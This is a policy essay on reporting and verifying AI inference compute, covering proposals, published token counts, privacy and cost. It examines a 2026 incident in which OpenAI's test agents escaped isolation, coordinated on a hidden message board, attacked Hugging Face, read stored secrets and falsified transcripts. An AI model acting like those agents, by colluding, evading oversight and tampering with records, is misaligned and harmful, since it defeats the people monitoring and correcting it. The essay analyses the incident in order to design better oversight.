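Fifteen of the twenty are rated "deployable", which means only that the underlying technology is in commercial use, not that an independent auditor could rely on it. Seven of the fifteen restrict what models or customers do, and only four are for monitoring. Attestation, certificates and proofs, the three verification tools that could best establish which model produced an answer, all fall short of the top rating. Ansari attributes attestation's lower rating to companies' product decisions, since the hardware is already on sale.

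Rating energy monitoring as speculative seems too harsh. Ansari acknowledges that data centres have power meters and that chips report their own power use, and attributes the gap to vendors choosing not to offer the data. Officials can also check a quarterly total with a meter for the whole site, without energy figures for each request.

No mechanism is adequate against a state-level operator, mainly because such an operator can run models on its own machines, outside any commercial platform. Attestation and signed records still have some value because they rely on cryptography, although a state might compromise the signing keys. The mechanisms work much better against users with few resources, and Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty adequate against them.

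These ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty mechanisms for readiness, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when raters always agree, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they did not. With so few ratings, changing one would move the higher figure by about 0.13. Only Ansari rated the mechanisms against the different kinds of operator and user. Ansari also searched the vendors' documents by keyword instead of reading them in full, and the documents do not cover companies that run openly published models on their own hardware.

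## Whether an inference reporting regime has been proposed

Nobody appears to have proposed a duty to report the whole record described above, including models, tokens, sessions and customers. *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, comes closest. It proposes that companies report every quarter how many operations they used to run their largest models. Other proposals would require reports on inference only in special cases, offer a way to measure it without requiring anyone to do so, or only note that current rules leave it out.

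### Proposals that name the gap

In September 2026, Ansari reviewed the research on governing inference and found that many writers agreed training thresholds were not enough, but none had worked out what a regime for inference would look like. Several wanted governments to judge models by what they can do instead of by compute. Watson, for example, proposed a weighted framework that would also account for inference scaling and the software that turns a model into an agent. Erben and colleagues limited their detailed defence of the EU's threshold to training and called enforcement for inference an open problem. Ansari's own ratings, described earlier, cover how ready the tools are, but not which companies would file reports, with whom, how often or above what volume.

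Heim and colleagues came closer to proposing a reporting duty in 2024. They wanted compute providers to record their customers' compute use, partly so that governments could follow national trends, but they treated reporting to a government as a separate matter. They also wanted providers to extend their checks to American customers using compute "at frontier AI thresholds", a test meant to identify the developers of the most advanced models.

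### Measures without a duty

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* offers a formula for policymakers who want a single number for a model's likely ability. It adds the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with a weight:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

The paper calls this measure imperfect and gives no values for the weights. Ord's rule of thumb suggests 1 for a and 0.7 for b, with logarithms to base 10. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10²⁶ operations of training, which needs 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer. A model with 10 billion parameters and 10²⁴ operations of training would normally need 10¹³, but suppose its developer lets it use 10,000 times as much. The two scores are nearly the same:

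26 + (0.7 × 14) = 35.8

24 + (0.7 × 17) = 35.9

A regulator could use such a score to find small models that make up for less training by using more compute when they answer. The score counts only the inference compute used for one answer. If it counted all the inference a company ran in a quarter, it would rise by 0.7 when ten times as many people used the model, although the model would be no more capable. The formula includes no threshold and no requirement to report.

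*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes using inference to help decide which models a training threshold covers. It recommends comparing the computation spent on each request with a normal level for a model with that much training, and counting the excess towards the threshold. It puts the normal level at around 10¹¹ operations for a model trained efficiently with 10²⁴ operations.

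That number is closer to the compute for one token than for one request. By the common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, such a model has roughly 90 billion parameters, so one token takes about 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations and a 500-token answer takes about 9 × 10¹³. An ordinary answer would therefore be some 900 times the normal level, close to the thousandfold increase that the paper uses as its example of excess. Measuring by the token would not help, because a model does almost the same work per token whether it reasons for 5,000 tokens or answers in 500. A workable rule would also have to specify a normal length for an answer.

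*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that developers give regulators an itemised report of the cost and compute of each activity, with the calculations behind them. The suggested activities are data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. The report would cover some inference, since testing a model means running it. Serving customers is not on the list, although adding it would be a small change.

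*Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026) sets out a detailed method for recording inference by customer, but its purpose is to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions from the AI services a company buys. The company starts with its token counts, or with messages or user seats if the supplier does not provide token counts, and then finds an emissions factor for the model and region. The accompanying dataset covers 18 versions of 16 openly published models and 143 cloud regions, with fallbacks for cases where the customer does not know exactly what it used. The company records emissions from model development on a separate line.

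Companies that followed this method would have to collect much of the data required for an inference record, and an auditor could compare their figures with the supplier's. The published inventories would still be a poor substitute for such a record, because they report emissions and would leave out private users and a developer's use of its own models.

### Proposals that impose a duty

In a 2024 comment to BIS, MIRI made an early proposal for inference reporting, asking for the share of each cluster's computing that went to inference. That share gives the volume of inference only if the owner also reports how much the cluster computed in total.

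Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, considers two changes. A law on frontier models could decide which models it covers by counting all the compute used to develop and deploy them, instead of only pre-training compute. Cloud companies could also watch for inference that used more compute than the model's training by some margin. Unless the user was authorised or trusted, the companies would report it to regulators, who could investigate.

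The number of reports would depend on whether the cloud company added up all use of a model or counted each customer separately. Adding up all use would make every very popular model reportable, since a billion users would match the training compute of the 70-billion-parameter model after about 90 answers each, as calculated earlier. A single customer would have to occupy about 16,000 H100s for a quarter, at 5 per cent utilisation, to use that much compute, so counting by customer would produce very few reports. The exemption for trusted parties could also exclude the largest developers, and therefore most of the inference.

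Caputo doubts that the scheme would work, because a model might reach dangerous abilities without using an extraordinary amount of compute. The earlier example of a 10,000-fold increase on one question supports this doubt, since the increased compute would still be only about a nine-millionth of what was used to train the 70-billion-parameter model. He also calls the scheme more intrusive than looking for large training runs, since the cloud company would have to learn something about what its customers were computing. He would use it only if the risks rose sharply.

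*Keep the Future Human* proposes more regular reporting. Companies would tell a regulator the total number of operations used to train and operate each model above 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Well-documented quarterly estimates would be enough at first, and the standard of proof would rise over time. Companies would also estimate the energy and money spent on each output. The figures are mainly meant to support legal limits on AI, including a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the total computation behind any output.

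The developer in the sample record would report 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for running its model that quarter. None of the existing rules described earlier requires this number. A regulator could compare it between companies and, with the number for every large model, follow the growth of inference over time. The number would not show whether a model of 100 billion parameters had processed 80 trillion tokens or one of 10 billion had processed 800 trillion. The provision also does not require the developer to report who the customers were, where the chips were or how many sessions ran at once.

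The threshold of 10¹⁸ operations per second needs a clearer definition. A footnote in the essay equates it with about 1,000 H100s or 100 B200s, but the H100 figure matches that chip's peak at 16 bits, while the B200 figure matches its peak at 4 bits. At 16 bits, reaching the threshold would take about 440 B200s. The appendix, however, defines the rate by the computation actually used to produce each output. By that definition, reaching the threshold at 10 per cent utilisation would take about 10,000 H100s.

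It is also unclear which outputs count together. The essay refers to limiting the inference of an AI system made of connected networks and other software. If the reporting threshold works the same way, a million unrelated chats with a 100-billion-parameter model would be a million small systems, each running at about 10¹³ operations per second. But 100,000 agents using that model to work together on one project, each writing 50 tokens a second, would reach the threshold. Most large chatbots would still be covered because of their training compute, but a popular small model might not be.

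In the last stage of the plan, every output would come with a cryptographically verified figure for the computation used to produce it, including training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, an answer that takes 10¹⁴ adds only a trillionth to the total, so the figure would be almost the same for a short answer and a very long one. Each output would also come with a rate in operations per second, which would show more about inference.

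*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the treaty behind the 16-chip limit discussed earlier. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²², but people could keep using existing models. Governments would have 120 days to register all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents with an international technical body, and would update the register at least every 90 days. For each cluster, they would report the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected.

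This is by far the lowest threshold in any of the proposals. At 10 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s could run only about 160 streams of a 100-billion-parameter model, so the register would miss few commercial services. It would give officials a nearly complete list of the hardware that could be running models, which they would need to compare reported use with available computing, but it would not record the use itself.

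According to Scher and colleagues, monitoring under the treaty starts with finding out whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips at first, and tamper-resistant mechanisms would later reduce the number of inspections. To enforce the limits on training, inspectors would have to recognise inference, but they would not have to measure how much of it took place.

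In reinforcement learning, it would be difficult even to distinguish training from inference. The treaty would prohibit further training of existing models above 10²³ operations. If a developer spends three-quarters of its operations on generating text, as in the earlier example, and inspectors classify that part as inference, the developer could use 4 × 10²³ operations in total without crossing the limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they describe the treaty as an end goal.

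| Proposal | Who would report | To whom | Threshold | Information about inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2024 comment | cluster owners | BIS | the BIS cluster threshold | share of each cluster's computing |
| Caputo | cloud companies | regulators | some margin above the model's training compute | unusually large use by parties without authorisation |
| *Keep the Future Human* | companies with large models | a regulator | 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ per second | total operations, quarterly at first |
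| Scher and colleagues | governments | an international technical body | 16 H100-equivalents | none in the register; inspectors would distinguish it from training |

### Internal deployment

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced models will run first inside the companies that build them, where few rules apply. Its recommendations include company policies on who may use such a model and for what, and sharing selected information about internal use with outsiders. They focus more on permission and risk than on how much inference companies run. California's SB 53 has since required summaries of the risks from internal use, but not figures for the amount of inference.

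Officials cannot check a developer's internal use against invoices, so a reported amount of compute would be especially useful there. A developer that reported its compute in the seven categories of *Measuring AI R&D Automation* would show how much went to its own coding agents.

### The search for a stand-alone duty

A search of arXiv, where AI researchers post many of their papers, found no proposal for a stand-alone duty to report inference volume. Ansari's review, which covers legal, policy and technical research, is consistent with that result.

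The search did not cover bills, consultation responses or think-tank papers from 2025 and 2026. The bills and comments described in earlier sections contain no duty to report inference, but they are only a selection, and most of the comments date from 2024. A consultation response or little-noticed bill could therefore contain such a proposal. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the idea has no established place in the research literature.

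### Agent and token counts that companies publish

Some companies voluntarily publish inference figures, usually to show how quickly their business is growing. The token counts below all come from company announcements in 2025.

| Company | Period | Published figure | Tokens in 30 days | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2025 | 1.3 quadrillion a month | 1,300 trillion | Google's products and services together |
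| Google | October 2025 | 7 billion a minute | about 300 trillion | customers' direct use through its API |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 billion a minute | about 260 trillion | its API |
| Microsoft | January–March 2025 | 100 trillion in the quarter | about 33 trillion | Foundry, its cloud service for AI models |

Google's token total is five times OpenAI's figure, but the two cover different ranges of products. Google's total includes features such as the AI summaries in its search engine, while OpenAI's figure leaves out ChatGPT, its main product. The two API figures are much closer.

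Adding up the table would give a meaningless total. Google's API tokens are presumably part of its larger figure, so they would be counted twice. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and the headline figures don't show whether any tokens are counted under both companies. The figures also cover different periods, and use was growing quickly. Google had reported 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025, little more than a third of its October figure. None of the headline figures separates input, output and cached tokens or gives model sizes, so even a total without double counting could not be converted into operations.

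The nearest thing to an official count is the Chinese figure mentioned earlier, of more than 140 trillion token calls a day, but this is a national total and is not broken down by company or model.

Anthropic has instead published a count of agents, saying in September 2026 that about 30,000 ran at any one time on the internal platform its researchers and engineers use most. The figure is unusual because it describes internal use, and it is similar to what the sample record's field for concurrent sessions would contain. It excludes agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and those run by its customers.

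Converting the number of agents into tokens requires several guesses. If all 30,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second, they would produce about 3.9 trillion tokens in 30 days. With a model of 100 billion active parameters at 10 per cent utilisation, they would need about 3,000 H100s, not counting the compute needed to process the text they read. If they spent nine-tenths of their time waiting for tests and other software to finish, both figures would be a tenth as large.

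## The case for and against collecting inference data

The case for making operators report their inference use rests on four premises:

1. The number and speed of running copies affect how much harm a model can do.
2. Operators' reports would show that number and speed.
3. A government would act differently if it had the figures.
4. The cost is tolerable.

### More copies and more risk

The best evidence for the first premise is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up a shared message board, and that about 700 later attacked Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, concluded that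 the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks.

The agents also worked too fast for people to follow. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

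A sceptic can reply that the circumstances mattered more than the number of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the board. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI reports that 93 per cent of those discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that no model had ever solved. It also found that its models could be over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. If agents acted independently, a hundred times as many in that setting would cause no more trouble than the original number.

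But these agents did not act independently. METR found that over 90 per cent of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. When one agent's discovery reaches hundreds of others, risk can grow faster than the number of copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly doubt that hundreds of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. The first premise therefore holds, but a count of copies needs context, because a million copies answering short questions may be less dangerous than a thousand with software tools and a shared server.

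### What a report would have shown in July

An aggregate report would not have revealed the attack. If each of the 1,200 agents wrote 50 tokens a second, together they would have written 60,000 a second, or 0.12 per cent of the 50 million that the example cluster can produce. Five days of this would be about 0.007 per cent of the cluster's quarterly output. The speed is an assumption, because OpenAI withheld some quantitative details from METR's report as intellectual property. Even at ten times that speed, the agents would have accounted for only about 1 per cent of the cluster's output while they ran.

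More detailed records would have shown more, at a higher cost.

| Record | What it would have shown | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly total | nothing unusual | a few hours of staff time |
| Daily figures by model and type of work | a large test of an unreleased model | frequent reports |
| Log of agents' network connections | agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | storage, and staff to investigate alerts |
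| Automated review of agents' reasoning | plans to cheat and to attack outside systems | running a second model on the agents' text |

The daily figures would have been little use as a warning. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, they would have used about 3 per cent of the example cluster, enough to notice if tests were reported on a separate line. But the company had started the test on purpose, so the figure would have looked normal.

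Reviewing the agents' reasoning is the most promising method. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though it said this after learning what to look for. METR spent about $400,000 in API credits investigating about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly $300 each. At that price, reviewing 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. Routine monitoring should be much cheaper, because METR also ran experiments and went over the data several times. A monitoring model a tenth the size of the agents' model, reading each token once, would add about a tenth to the computation used to generate the tokens.

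The company would have to keep such records where agents could not change them. METR found clear signs that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 transcripts, mostly in small tests. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

OpenAI also had warnings that it did not fully act on. On June 27, an alert led its staff to discover that the agents were using an internal server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the server offline and blocked some of the agents' methods, then resumed its cyber tests on July 7. More data would have helped only if it had reached someone willing to stop the test.

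Inference records would have been more useful after the attack. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the model's family by July 23, but it later found another version with little traffic and shut that down on July 29. A record of every version that had run, including those with very little use, would have given officials a list to check against the company's statement. A minimum volume for reporting could have excluded this version. Heim and colleagues also expect compute providers' records to help investigators trace responsibility after an incident. The second premise therefore holds for large workloads and for some questions after an incident, but not for early warning of a small one.

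### Models on private hardware

Operators' reports would also miss openly published, or "open-weight", models that people run on their own machines. Generating 60,000 tokens a second with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes about 120 H100s, or fifteen servers, at 10 per cent utilisation. That is too few to reach any hardware threshold now in force. Only the proposed treaty's register would include these servers.

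Ansari cites Alexander's argument that highly capable open-weight models make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete. Even on commercial services, a user can spread requests across many accounts, so each account's total may look ordinary.

Inference on private hardware is probably a small part of the total. If a million home computers each generated 20 tokens a second for an hour a day, their combined average would be about 830,000 tokens a second, less than 2 per cent of the example cluster's output. Officials could leave these computers out of national statistics without much error, but a search for a hidden group of agents would have to include them, because someone avoiding attention would have good reason to use private hardware.

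### What officials would do with the figures

Officials could use inference totals to look for large workloads that a company had not explained, but ordinary growth makes these hard to spot. Google's reported token volume grew by about 22 per cent a month between May and October 2025. At that rate, a hidden workload that added 10 per cent to the total would look like two weeks of normal growth.

Officials could instead compare a company's tokens with its chip-hours and invoices for the same period, although the checks described earlier could miss substantial unreported work. A sudden rise in internal use is a better signal because customer demand cannot explain it. The developer in the sample record had an average of 7,700 internal sessions. If that rose to 77,000 in a quarter, officials could ask what the agents were doing, which systems they could reach and who was supervising them. The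 company might have a harmless explanation, but officials would need the earlier figure to notice the rise.

Growth in inference is not a problem when a model's expected use is zero. On July 25, OpenAI stopped training and running the internal model mainly responsible for the attack. If a government had ordered or relied on such a shutdown, it could use later reports to check whether the company had recorded any further use of that model.

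Requesting these figures only when needed would be enough for a government to check a shutdown, but not to notice a tenfold rise in internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue more broadly for collecting information now, because regulation should help governments understand the risks before clearly dangerous properties appear. Their argument is persuasive up to a point, but it could justify collecting almost anything. A government should decide in advance which changes would lead to an inquiry or an inspection.

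A government would also need people who could judge the answers. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate the risks of frontier models. Adding up tokens is much easier than evaluating a model, but deciding whether 77,000 internal agents are dangerous may be just as hard. The third premise is the weakest of the four because it depends on abilities and plans that a government may not have.

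### Privacy, trade secrets and security

The effect on privacy depends mainly on whether a government collects totals or individual requests. The sample record covers 20 trillion output tokens in a few dozen figures. If the average answer has 500 tokens, a log of each request in the same quarter would have 40 billion entries. Even without the text of the requests, someone could use the times and accounts in the log to see when a law firm or a newspaper was unusually busy.

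Training rules avoid most of this problem because, as Caputo notes, governments can track large training runs while keeping regulatory burdens away from users. Ansari adds that the law on monitoring individual queries is less developed than the technology. Governments have imposed similar duties before, such as the laws Heim and colleagues mention that make communications companies keep data on their customers' activities for a set time. But this precedent does not show that a government needs inference data.

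A reporting rule could require companies to submit inference totals without handing over their request logs. The totals would still identify large customers, so an agency would have to limit who could see those entries.

Companies would have a stronger objection about trade secrets. A rival could use a detailed record to infer a developer's model size, costs and largest customers. OpenAI's redactions suggest that companies consider even the length of an agent's run sensitive. Confidential filing would help, but publishing industry totals could still reveal secrets. If two companies accounted for nearly all of a total, each could subtract its own figure and closely estimate the other's. The agency would have to withhold such totals or combine them with others.

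A central collection would also attract thieves. If each entry in the 40-billion-request log took 100 bytes, the log would be four terabytes and fit on one hard drive. AI companies cannot guarantee security either. During the July events, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). If an agency held only quarterly totals and inspected detailed logs at the company, a breach of the agency would expose much less data.

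### The cost of reporting

Based on the regulators' estimates given earlier, the paperwork would cost a company roughly $7,000 to $67,000 a year, assuming $200 an hour. The low end uses the EIA's figure for its energy survey, which comes to 35 hours for four reports a year, and the high end uses BIS's 2024 estimate of 333 hours per company. The first reports would cost more because companies would have to combine figures from several systems.

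These amounts are small for a large developer. Renting the 20,000 chips in the sample record costs about $86 million a quarter at $2 per chip-hour. Technical verification could cost far more than the paperwork. If signed statements from the chips reduced output by 1 per cent, the loss would be about $0.9 million a quarter, and at 15 per cent about $13 million.

The paperwork would be a larger burden for small companies. A host with 100 H100s would pay about $1.75 million a year for them at the same price, and paperwork at the higher estimate would add nearly 4 per cent to that cost. A government could give such hosts a shorter form or exempt them, but an exemption would reduce coverage, since a host only slightly larger could run as many agents as took part in the July message board. The fourth premise holds for quarterly totals from large operators, but it is much more doubtful for request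 logs or technical verification of every chip.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies instead of setting rules for particular models or uses. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much this year. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion would pay for about 57,000 H100s running for a year.

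Some writers compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the company's internal processes fail. A drug manufacturer's actions, by contrast, do not usually make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Rules for an AI company could cover weak protection of its research secrets, poor vetting of staff or the use of an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. A rule based on one model's training compute could miss all of these.

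This approach also avoids some difficult questions about compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a training total should include failed runs that the developer restarts, and what "training" would mean for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that training compute is relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and that a high threshold exempts small developers. This argument was stronger when nearly all training compute went to pre-training, and a spending threshold can also exempt small developers.

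Spending is also hard to define. Anthropic counts some internal use as R&D, but another developer might record the same kind of use as an operating cost. A company that ran other developers' open-weight models on 57,000 H100s but did no research would fall outside the sample law, however much inference it sold.

Regulating companies is still compatible with collecting inference data. Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly address which companies a law should cover and leave its specific requirements open. A law that used their spending test could also require quarterly inference reports and add a second test for companies that only serve models.

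An industry body could set the details and update the definitions of tokens and sessions faster than a legislature. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. The Cato Institute article cites FINRA, which regulates American securities firms, as an example. Critics fear that the industry would control the body or that the body would regulate too heavily. The Lawfare article's answer is to design its governance and supervision carefully.

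### Incident reports, capability tests and evaluators on site

Incident reporting would have addressed the July attack more directly than inference totals. If OpenAI had been required to report the June 27 discovery within 72 hours, officials would have known by June 30, eleven days before the agents breached Hugging Face. This assumes the rule covered failures of internal controls before they caused outside harm, and that OpenAI recognised the discovery as reportable. Since its staff saw no need to stop the test, they might not have reported it. Inference reports don't depend on anyone recognising a problem, but officials couldn't have identified this one from them.

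METR wants independent investigations after incidents like the one involving Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

Capability tests measure what a model can do, regardless of its training compute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks. Such a definition could cover a small model that becomes dangerous when it reasons for longer. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous property brings a model under regulation, developers have a reason not to look for it. Having the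 government run the tests could reduce that problem. But a test of one agent can miss what hundreds can do together, and the July attack began during a capability test.

Evaluators working inside a company could examine both the models and how the company uses them. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and could read unredacted transcripts, which no quarterly report would contain. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice as gaps in the data became clear. Permanent evaluators could ask for missing data immediately and might notice a problem before it became an incident.

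The value of outside evaluations depends on the evaluators' independence. METR worked under an agreed scope, could not run the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from its report. METR also says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill.

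Evaluators would also benefit from inference records. METR found that its data lacked a small part of the agents' activity. If a company's serving software had recorded two billion tokens for a test, but the transcripts the company shared contained only one billion, evaluators would know to ask for the rest.
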